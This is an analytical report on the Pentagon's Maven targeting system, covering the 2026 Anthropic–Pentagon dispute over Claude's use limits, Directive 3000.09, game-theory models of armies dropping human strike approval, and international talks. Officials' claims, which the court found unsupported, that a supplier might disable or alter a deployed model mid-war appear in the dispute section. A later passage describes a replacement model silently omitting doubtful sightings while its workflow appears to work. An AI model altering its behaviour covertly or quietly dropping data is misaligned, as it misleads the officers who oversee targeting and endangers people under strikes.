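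Suppose a company shows the Pentagon a tool that ranks the aircraft able to strike a suspected launcher. Before a headquarters can rely on it every day, somebody has to find funding that lasts beyond the trial, approve the tool's security, connect it to classified networks, train operators, rewrite the staff's procedures, and decide what officers may do with the rankings.

A military project gets lasting funding when it becomes a programme of record, a formally approved purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Maven lacked that status for nine years, during which its suppliers and owners changed. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI, and Palantir took over as the main company, according to CSIS. The Pentagon's intelligence office ran the project until 2022. The Biden administration then split it between the National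 Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which built the computer-vision models, and the Pentagon's AI office, which paid for the software licences. In October 2022, an official blamed Congress for holding up the change (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered all oversight of Maven moved to the AI office within 30 days. Harper reports that Feinberg gave the Pentagon until the end of the fiscal year, 30 September, to make Maven a programme of record. He argued that this status would bring "stable funding", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The $2.3 billion requested for 2027 covers the Joint Fires Network as well as Maven, and Congress still has to approve it.

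Permanent funding took longer than any other step, but units started using Maven without waiting for it. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, linked the latest growth to the war in Iran, but the figures are only weak evidence for this because growth was about as fast in peacetime. The number of users grew about two and a half times in the eight months before January and roughly doubled in the eight months after. The counts also don't distinguish officers who approve targets from those who open the map once a month.

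Much of this growth depended on a large contract and on commands that wanted the software. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling in 2025 to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. From 1 October 2026, the Marine Corps offered accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers. Defense One reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, which gives a headquarters a good reason to adopt it and makes going back harder.

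Security approval was slow too. Anthropic, whose model Claude supplied Maven's language abilities, was vetted for 18 months before it received a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The cloud companies and the Pentagon also test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. An approved model still needs computing power to run, which Mazol called one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the department can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. In September he was asking Congress to fund government-owned data centres under a programme called AI Arsenal.

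Training came late. The Army held a week of instruction for Maven trainers from 23 to 27 February 2026, and the war in Iran began the next day. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) reports that instructors were still developing a standard eight-hour course for operators in March. The Army's staff college also planned to add Maven to its core curriculum. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said Maven's use was "being fielded so fast" that instructors had to catch up. Doctrine also came late. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that operational units take the software and then rebuild their own process around it, so at least some of the new procedures came from units already using it.

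### The dispute over what Claude may do

Maven's dependence on Claude became a problem when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how Claude could be used. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

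In autumn 2025 the two sides were discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also said that dropping its limits on these uses would contradict its values. Better models could resolve the concern about reliability, but not those about surveillance or the company's values.

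Secretary of War Pete Hegseth objected mainly to a company having any say, accusing Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting. He later added that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call in real time for an exception to a restriction. If his account is right, the concern is serious, because an officer with minutes to stop an attack can't wait for a company's approval.

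The California court found little support for most of this. Michael's memo did not explain how Anthropic could interfere, and no one rebutted the company's evidence that it can't alter or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic also can't see the military's prompts. Its two restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing, so they depended on the Pentagon choosing to honour them.

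They also didn't affect Maven's ordinary use, in which people approve each strike (level 3), but they would have mattered at level 5 and probably at level 4. The contract term "any lawful use" isn't a plan to let Claude fire missiles, but accepting it removes one party that could refuse if the Pentagon later made such a plan.

The Pentagon has a good argument that suppliers shouldn't decide this. Voters can't change a company's usage policy, and another company can always offer looser terms. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but the government went considerably further than that.

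On 24 February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security. Three days later, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and told defence contractors to stop all business with it.

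### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. By November 2026, Anthropic had won one case and was losing the other.

On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. It also found that the designation exceeded the authority granted by the law Hegseth had used. The judge wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers but not to punish a critic. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

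The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Pentagon reviewed the designation and reaffirmed it in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one, holding that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive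 rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Neither ruling settles whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough to choose targets. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those worries apply equally to whatever model replaces Claude, so they are better reasons to test every model thoroughly than to prefer one supplier over another.

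### How hard it was to replace one model

Installing a different model is easier than rebuilding the software that depends on the old one. A source close to Palantir called the installation "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows were built with Claude, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026).

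For example, a workflow might ask the model for every launcher sighting of the past week and pass the coordinates to a program that compares them with the no-strike list. If a replacement model writes the coordinates in another format, the program may reject them, and staff would notice. If it leaves out sightings it rates as doubtful, the workflow still appears to work but produces a shorter list. Somebody has to check each workflow for both kinds of failure.

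The Pentagon also had no substitute ready. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model it had authorised in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). Michael recalled a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders understood how dependent they were. US forces then used Claude through Maven in the war in Iran, which began the day after Trump's order.

On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide their models on classified networks. On 31 August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the department's general AI portal (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal is separate from Maven, and CSIS could not establish which of the new suppliers' models, if any, Maven would use.

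The dispute set the Pentagon's work back by months, but it is unlikely to stop the military from using language models for targeting. With several suppliers available, a refusal by one will matter less next time.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It does not ban them, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a person does not have to approve every strike.

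The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, as one that selects and engages targets by itself once activated. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that developers have tested the weapon realistically and that it can operate within the limits its commanders set. Some supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles, don't need this review. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

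The directive applies only to weapons, so it does not cover decision-support software. Maven and Agent Network can rank targets for a whole theatre without the senior review that a single new self-targeting drone would need. The law of war and the Pentagon's testing rules still apply to how people use these systems.

Adding a countdown to Maven would bring the combination of software and missile under the directive, because no operator would then have to act. The directive therefore requires a review when someone openly moves a system from level 3 to level 4, but not when a level 3 system comes to work as level 4 through habit.

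"Any lawful use" is also broader than it may sound, because the directive is department policy, not a statute, and a secretary can rewrite it. Congress has mostly asked for information about such changes. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of modifying the directive. The act for fiscal 2025 added a requirement for yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

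A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others would have denied federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it, but the 2025 act included a weaker statement of policy on keeping people in nuclear decisions. All these measures concern weapons, so they also would not cover an agent that only filters what an officer sees.

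### Attempts to go faster

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy put the "any lawful use" clause into all the Pentagon's AI contracts. The strategy's 30-day target for deploying new models looks feasible for a supplier the Pentagon has already cleared, but clearing a new one could take far longer, as it did with Anthropic.

The second attempt is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. According to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, it would be the military's 12th combatant command. It would also have "service-like authorities", a term that usually means a command can buy its own equipment and train its own people. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that it is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with the technology.

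Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology, and that the command should change how the Pentagon buys, tests and deploys drones. Putting all three jobs under one commander would remove a lot of waiting between offices. But a commander whose task is to field more autonomous systems would have a reason to accept weak test results, so the testers should report to somebody else. The plan could also create new delays, because each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*), and every component is another headquarters to consult.

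Renaming the AI office did far less to concentrate authority than Feinberg's March memo, which gave the office control of Maven. The office became the Super Intelligence Office under an executive order of 29 September that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one.

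### Which delays are worth keeping

A delay works as a safety check if somebody uses the time to look for faults in the software and can stop it after finding one. By this test, the longest delay in Maven's history mostly slowed adoption without serving as a safety check.

| Step | In Maven's case | What the step can catch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent funding | Nine years until the order | Waste, and uses that Congress opposes | Mostly friction |
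| Security approval | 18 months to clear Anthropic; tests for each new model | Leaks, hidden access, unsafe code | A check, with some friction |
| Classified networks | One authorised language model until early 2026; too little secure computing | Little that security approval would miss | Friction |
| Training and doctrine | Standard course still in development when the war began | Officers who can't tell when the software is wrong | A check that came late |
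| Supplier's terms | Two prohibited uses, until the dispute | Uses for which the supplier thinks its model unfit | A check, but easy to replace |
| Authority | Senior review for autonomous weapons, none for software that recommends | Delegation that nobody has examined | A check with a large gap |

Delays in adoption can protect people by accident. If Maven had reached 100,000 users in 2019, far more officers would have relied on much weaker image recognition. But slow funding also delays improvements, including the warnings about outdated intelligence that the Pentagon added after the strike on the school in Minab. A deliberate check holds back fewer improvements because it delays only the software that needs more work.

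The Pentagon could adopt AI much faster without giving up much safety. It could fund useful software sooner, build secure data centres, keep several suppliers cleared and let one office's security approval count in another. None of this requires shorter tests of new models or less training. An eight-hour course may even be too short, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people who know only a little about AI tend to rely on it too much. Operators probably need practice on cases where Maven is wrong, as well as lessons in how to use it.

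The January strategy lists testing among its "blockers", so it doesn't distinguish very well between delays from paperwork and delays from testing. Paperwork can be cut to save time at little risk, but cutting tests shifts risk to the people under the strikes. Most of the remaining checks are also rules the Pentagon wrote for itself. The deputy secretary who ordered Maven's expansion can also waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon if the military need is urgent enough.

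## Does military rivalry push armies to hand over decisions?

The most likely reason for a government to call a weapon urgent is that a rival seems to be moving faster. If quicker decisions win battles, each side gains by removing the steps at which officers approve strikes. A government may also remove them only because it fears its enemy already has. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma". He said governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

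In game theory, a prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

### Two armies and one approval step

Suppose two armies, North and South, each decide whether an officer must approve every strike. A higher number means the war goes better for that side.

| | South keeps approval | South removes approval |
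|---|---|---|
| **North keeps approval** | 3 each | North 1, South 4 |
| **North removes approval** | North 4, South 1 | 2 each |

If South keeps approval, North gets 4 by removing its own and 3 by keeping it. If South removes approval, North gets 2 by removing its own and 1 by keeping it. Each side does better by removing approval whatever the other does, so both remove it and get 2, when they could have had 3 by both keeping it.

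These numbers leave out the mistakes that officers would have stopped, such as shooting down a friendly aircraft or firing scarce missiles at decoys. Let e be how much an army loses from its own system's errors after it removes approval. If South keeps approval, North gets 4 − e by removing it and 3 by keeping it. If South removes approval, North gets 2 − e by removing it and 1 by keeping it. Either way, keeping approval is better when e is greater than 1. At e = 0.5, both armies remove approval and get 1.5 each. At e = 1.5, both keep it and get 3 each, even without a treaty.

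The loss e can also differ between the two sides, so one side may do better to keep approval even after its rival removes it. If e is 0.5 for South and 1.5 for North, South removes approval. This leaves North worse off, but copying South would lower North's result further, from 1 to 0.5.

Leaders have to estimate e, and they may do it badly. Suppose a general thinks e is probably 0.5 but has a one in five chance of being 3. The average is 1 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3), so the general has no reason to prefer either choice. If an impressive demonstration makes the general forget the bad case, the estimate falls to 0.5 and the general stops requiring approval. Leaders may also count only part of the harm. If e is 1.5 but half of it comes from harm to foreign civilians that the government ignores, the government will act as if e were 0.75.

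Fear plays no part in this version, because each army's best choice is the same whatever its rival does. It matters when moving first brings little advantage. Suppose an army that removes approval while its rival keeps it gets only 2.5, perhaps because its errors cost it allies, and the other numbers stay as in the table. Each army would now rather keep approval if the other does, but remove it if the other has. If p is the probability that the rival has removed approval, the average results are:

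keeping approval: 3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p

removing approval: 2.5(1 − p) + 2p = 2.5 − 0.5p

An army does better to remove officers' approval once it believes the chance that its rival has already done so is above one third. Two armies that would both prefer to keep their officers in charge could therefore both remove approval if each thought that chance was 40 percent.

### Theories of a race for speed

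In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, reported that some Chinese military writers expected combat to become too fast for human thinking. At that point, which they called a "singularity" on the battlefield, commanders would have to give machines much of the power to decide. These were forecasts by individual writers, not official doctrine. The forecasts also depend on the rest of war speeding up along with the decisions, but tanks still need time to turn around and ships still need time to cross an ocean.

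*When Speed Kills* (2019), by Michael Horowitz, examines how speed could affect a crisis. A government that fears losing a war within hours has a reason to strike early or to let its weapons act without waiting for orders. The danger is greater because a rival can't tell how autonomous a weapon is by looking at it. In the game above, p can stay high even when both armies are behaving well.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents a more general model of teams competing to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. The model also includes enmity, which ranges from 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

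With two teams that know each other's ability, the leader can be only so careful before the other team overtakes it. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under s minus the lead, and that is roughly what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − enmity). The follower holds back only while the second amount is at least as large, so the leader's safety is:

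s = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity rises to 1, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The danger is therefore greatest when the leader is only slightly ahead of a rival it hates.

In the model, teams also take more risks when they know more about one another's ability. This is compatible with the example of the fearful armies, in which better information would reassure both, because the effect depends on what the armies learn. An army has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is nearly as capable, but a reason to wait if it learns that the rival still requires approval. The model fits battlefield command imperfectly because it has one winner and one possible disaster, whereas in a war both armies' systems operate at once and each army suffers the consequences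 of its own mistakes.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre disputes the term "arms race" for military competition in AI. He argues that an arms race means rivals driving each other to abnormal levels of military spending, and that AI then took up less than 1 percent of the US defence budget. In his view, countries were adopting a general-purpose technology, much as they had adopted computers. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), however, describes an arms race in new military technology that is speeding up the development and use of autonomous weapons.

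Scharre's spending figure is old, and the Pentagon has since requested $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology. His objection is still useful, because removing an approval step costs so little that it would hardly show up in a budget. He accepts that militaries could push each other into faster operations and weaker safety checks without an arms race in the usual sense.

### What governments say about their rivals

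Officials in all four countries compare themselves with a rival. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said in September that advantage would go to the side that can see, understand, decide and act first, according to *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's January AI strategy accepts that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users want. In the game's terms, this treats e as small compared with the benefit of speed.

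China's 2019 defence white paper warned of technological surprise and a widening gap with leading militaries. Russian military scholars compare their country's drone-management software with Ukraine's, and Tsvok compares Ukraine's speed with Russia's.

These statements are weaker evidence than they look, because officials and companies cite rivals to win funding whether or not the rival is their real reason. According to The Washington Times (2026), executives at Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon, urged the United States in January 2026 to use its "first-mover advantage before adversaries do", and cited China's work on "command brains". They also complained that American operational plans take two years to write and are often out of date when printed, a practical problem that involves no rival.

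Some claims about rivals go beyond the public evidence. The retired general Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans. His example was a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement, but he gave no evidence about any particular programme. Such a weapon, like the turret Tsvok would accept, falls far short of an AI commander, and there is little public evidence that China has fielded one. An American general who believed Coffman, or a Chinese general who read Scale AI's report, might put p well above one third.

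### Jamming and other pressures from the enemy

Enemy jamming has probably done more than enemy AI to make armies delegate decisions, because an officer can't approve anything over a dead radio link. The Associated Press reports that many newer systems in Ukraine are designed to become more autonomous when jammed, and Caine described drones that keep flying towards their targets after losing their links.

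If a drone flies at 20 metres a second and loses contact 500 metres from its target, it steers itself for only 25 seconds. But if jamming covers the whole search area, the army can either let the drone choose a target or give up the attack. Jamming would create this pressure even if the enemy had no AI.

There is one public account of Ukrainian drones making that choice. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, said that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with instructions to attack whatever they saw and no video link. Operators later flew over the area and found that the drones had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media's August 2026 article *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* places the attack two years earlier and calls his account the only evidence so far that such weapons have killed soldiers.

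The same article reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets. Ukraine is fighting for survival against a larger army, so the rule is evidence that rivalry does not always lead to delegation. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because the ministry itself lists drones that find a target and act according to their "mission logic". Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use "whatever means possible". Ukraine's practice so far falls between his prediction and the ministry's rule.

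The Cold War is a stronger example of restraint. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how they considered a fully automatic system for launching the response and rejected it. They instead built Perimeter, which could pass the power to launch to a few duty officers in a deep bunker but left the decision to them. The rivalry was intense, but a false alarm could have led to nuclear war. Liang (2024) reports in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that the Biden administration likewise wanted a human always "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear weapons.

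US forces kept human approval during their campaign in Iran, but the campaign is a poor test of either view. The enemy could not match their pace, so officers had little reason to fear that waiting for approval would lose them the war.

### A race to buy software or a race to remove people

Most of this evidence is about fielding better decision support, not removing approval. Caine's four verbs could all describe officers with better maps. Maven, Delta and China's search for faster data analysis show militaries competing to give commanders more information sooner. They could do that for years while keeping every approval step.

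However, as the rest of the work gets faster, approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a strike takes 20 minutes from sighting to launch, including one minute for an officer to approve it. Removing the officer saves 5 percent of the time. If software cuts the other 19 minutes to two, removing the officer saves a third. The officer is no slower than before, but an impatient commander will see approval as the largest remaining delay. This pressure underlies Tsvok's worry that people may eventually slow decisions down.

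Saving a minute by removing human approval matters far more against a missile that will land in 90 seconds than in a strike on a bridge. A race to remove approval is therefore most likely where both sides must react to fast weapons, and the need for speed alone is much less likely to spread it to a whole campaign. It could still spread if a government concluded from good results in air defence that the same software could be trusted with strikes on bridges.

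### What an agreement would have to detect

If e is above 1, armies keep approval out of self-interest and need no agreement. If fear is the problem, an agreement only has to persuade each side that the other is probably keeping its officers. With e at 0.5 and the numbers in the original table, both sides would gain from an agreement, but each would be tempted to cheat.

Suppose those numbers are monthly results. A cheat gets 3.5 a month instead of 3 while nobody notices, and 1.5 once the rival finds out and removes approval too. In a 12-month war, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than nine months, because gaining 0.5 a month for nine months only offsets losing 1.5 a month for the other three. Slow inspection could therefore work in a long war, but it would be useless in a four-day war.

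Even with enough time, inspectors would find it hard to verify that humans approve strikes. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. Staff could also change a software setting to remove the approval step after inspectors had watched officers use it. Reading the code would help, but few armies would show an enemy how their targeting works.

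Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armies would keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did, and deposit a short digital fingerprint of it with an outside body. If someone later questioned an attack, the army could release the full record, and the fingerprint would reveal any alteration. The scheme protects secrets reasonably well, but an army could leave an attack out of the records, and a record of an officer pressing a button doesn't prove that the officer considered the target.

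### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for particular weapons. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to move to negotiations, and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

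That majority had little power at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November, because the convention works by consensus, which lets any member block a decision. The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

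Government experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. Russia also cited its own earlier paper, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement.

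*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes Switzerland, which chaired the conference, calling the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are fair, since the experts have a drafting task and a timetable, but either the United States or Russia can still stop the draft from becoming law.

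The talks concern autonomous weapons, so even a strong protocol could restrict armies only from removing human approval, not from competing to build better decision support. Maven would probably stay outside the rules, as it does under the Pentagon's directive. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the consensus rule, as Løvold recommends. That treaty might influence many armies, but the United States and Russia wouldn't have to join, so it would do little to reduce any fear of those two.

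### The military AI summits

A separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers decision support as well as weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea started it, and its documents are voluntary. Support from the two largest military powers has fallen with each meeting, as RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) describes:

| Summit | States endorsing the document | United States | China |
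|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 40 by late February | No | No |

The list of endorsing states in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spanish Foreign Ministry, 2026) has since grown to 45. It does not include Russia, but it does include Ukraine, so at least one country at war was willing to endorse human responsibility for AI-powered weapons.

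Rivalry with China may not be the main reason for the fall in support. Waldersee reports that delegates told Reuters tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate, and that an adviser to the process said some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The 2026 document has 20 principles on matters such as testing, training and clear chains of command.

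Nobody checks whether the signatories do what they agreed to. The document asks states to share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security", and an army could use that exception to withhold exactly what a rival would want to know. The summits are more useful for allies, who already share some secrets and have less reason to cheat one another.

### What the United States and China have agreed

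In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that he also said the statement did not arise from any concern that either side was about to hand over control.

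Neither country can verify that the other is keeping this promise, and the statement includes no process for doing so. The promise may hold anyway, because an error with nuclear weapons would be so destructive that both governments would keep human control even without a promise. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either side could still let AI interpret radar and satellite warnings. A president with ten minutes to respond would depend heavily on that interpretation.

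Both governments have avoided firmer commitments. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. The A Coruña document also left out an expert commission's recommendation for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear use.

President Donald Trump and Xi went further in words at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Within a day, the United States helped to block a mandate for binding rules in Geneva. The two positions are compatible, since a government can intend to keep people involved and still refuse to be legally bound to do so.

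Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. What it permits depends largely on the word "involved". An officer who studies a target for ten minutes and one who approves it in 20 seconds are both involved. A general who sets a campaign's aims and lets software choose every target could claim to be involved too, so the two leaders' wording might permit even level 5.

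In September the two countries had also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If the channel covers military systems, it could limit the damage from an error without either side opening its software to inspection. If a drone swarm crossed a border by mistake, for example, one government could call the other to explain, though the other would still have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether to believe the explanation.
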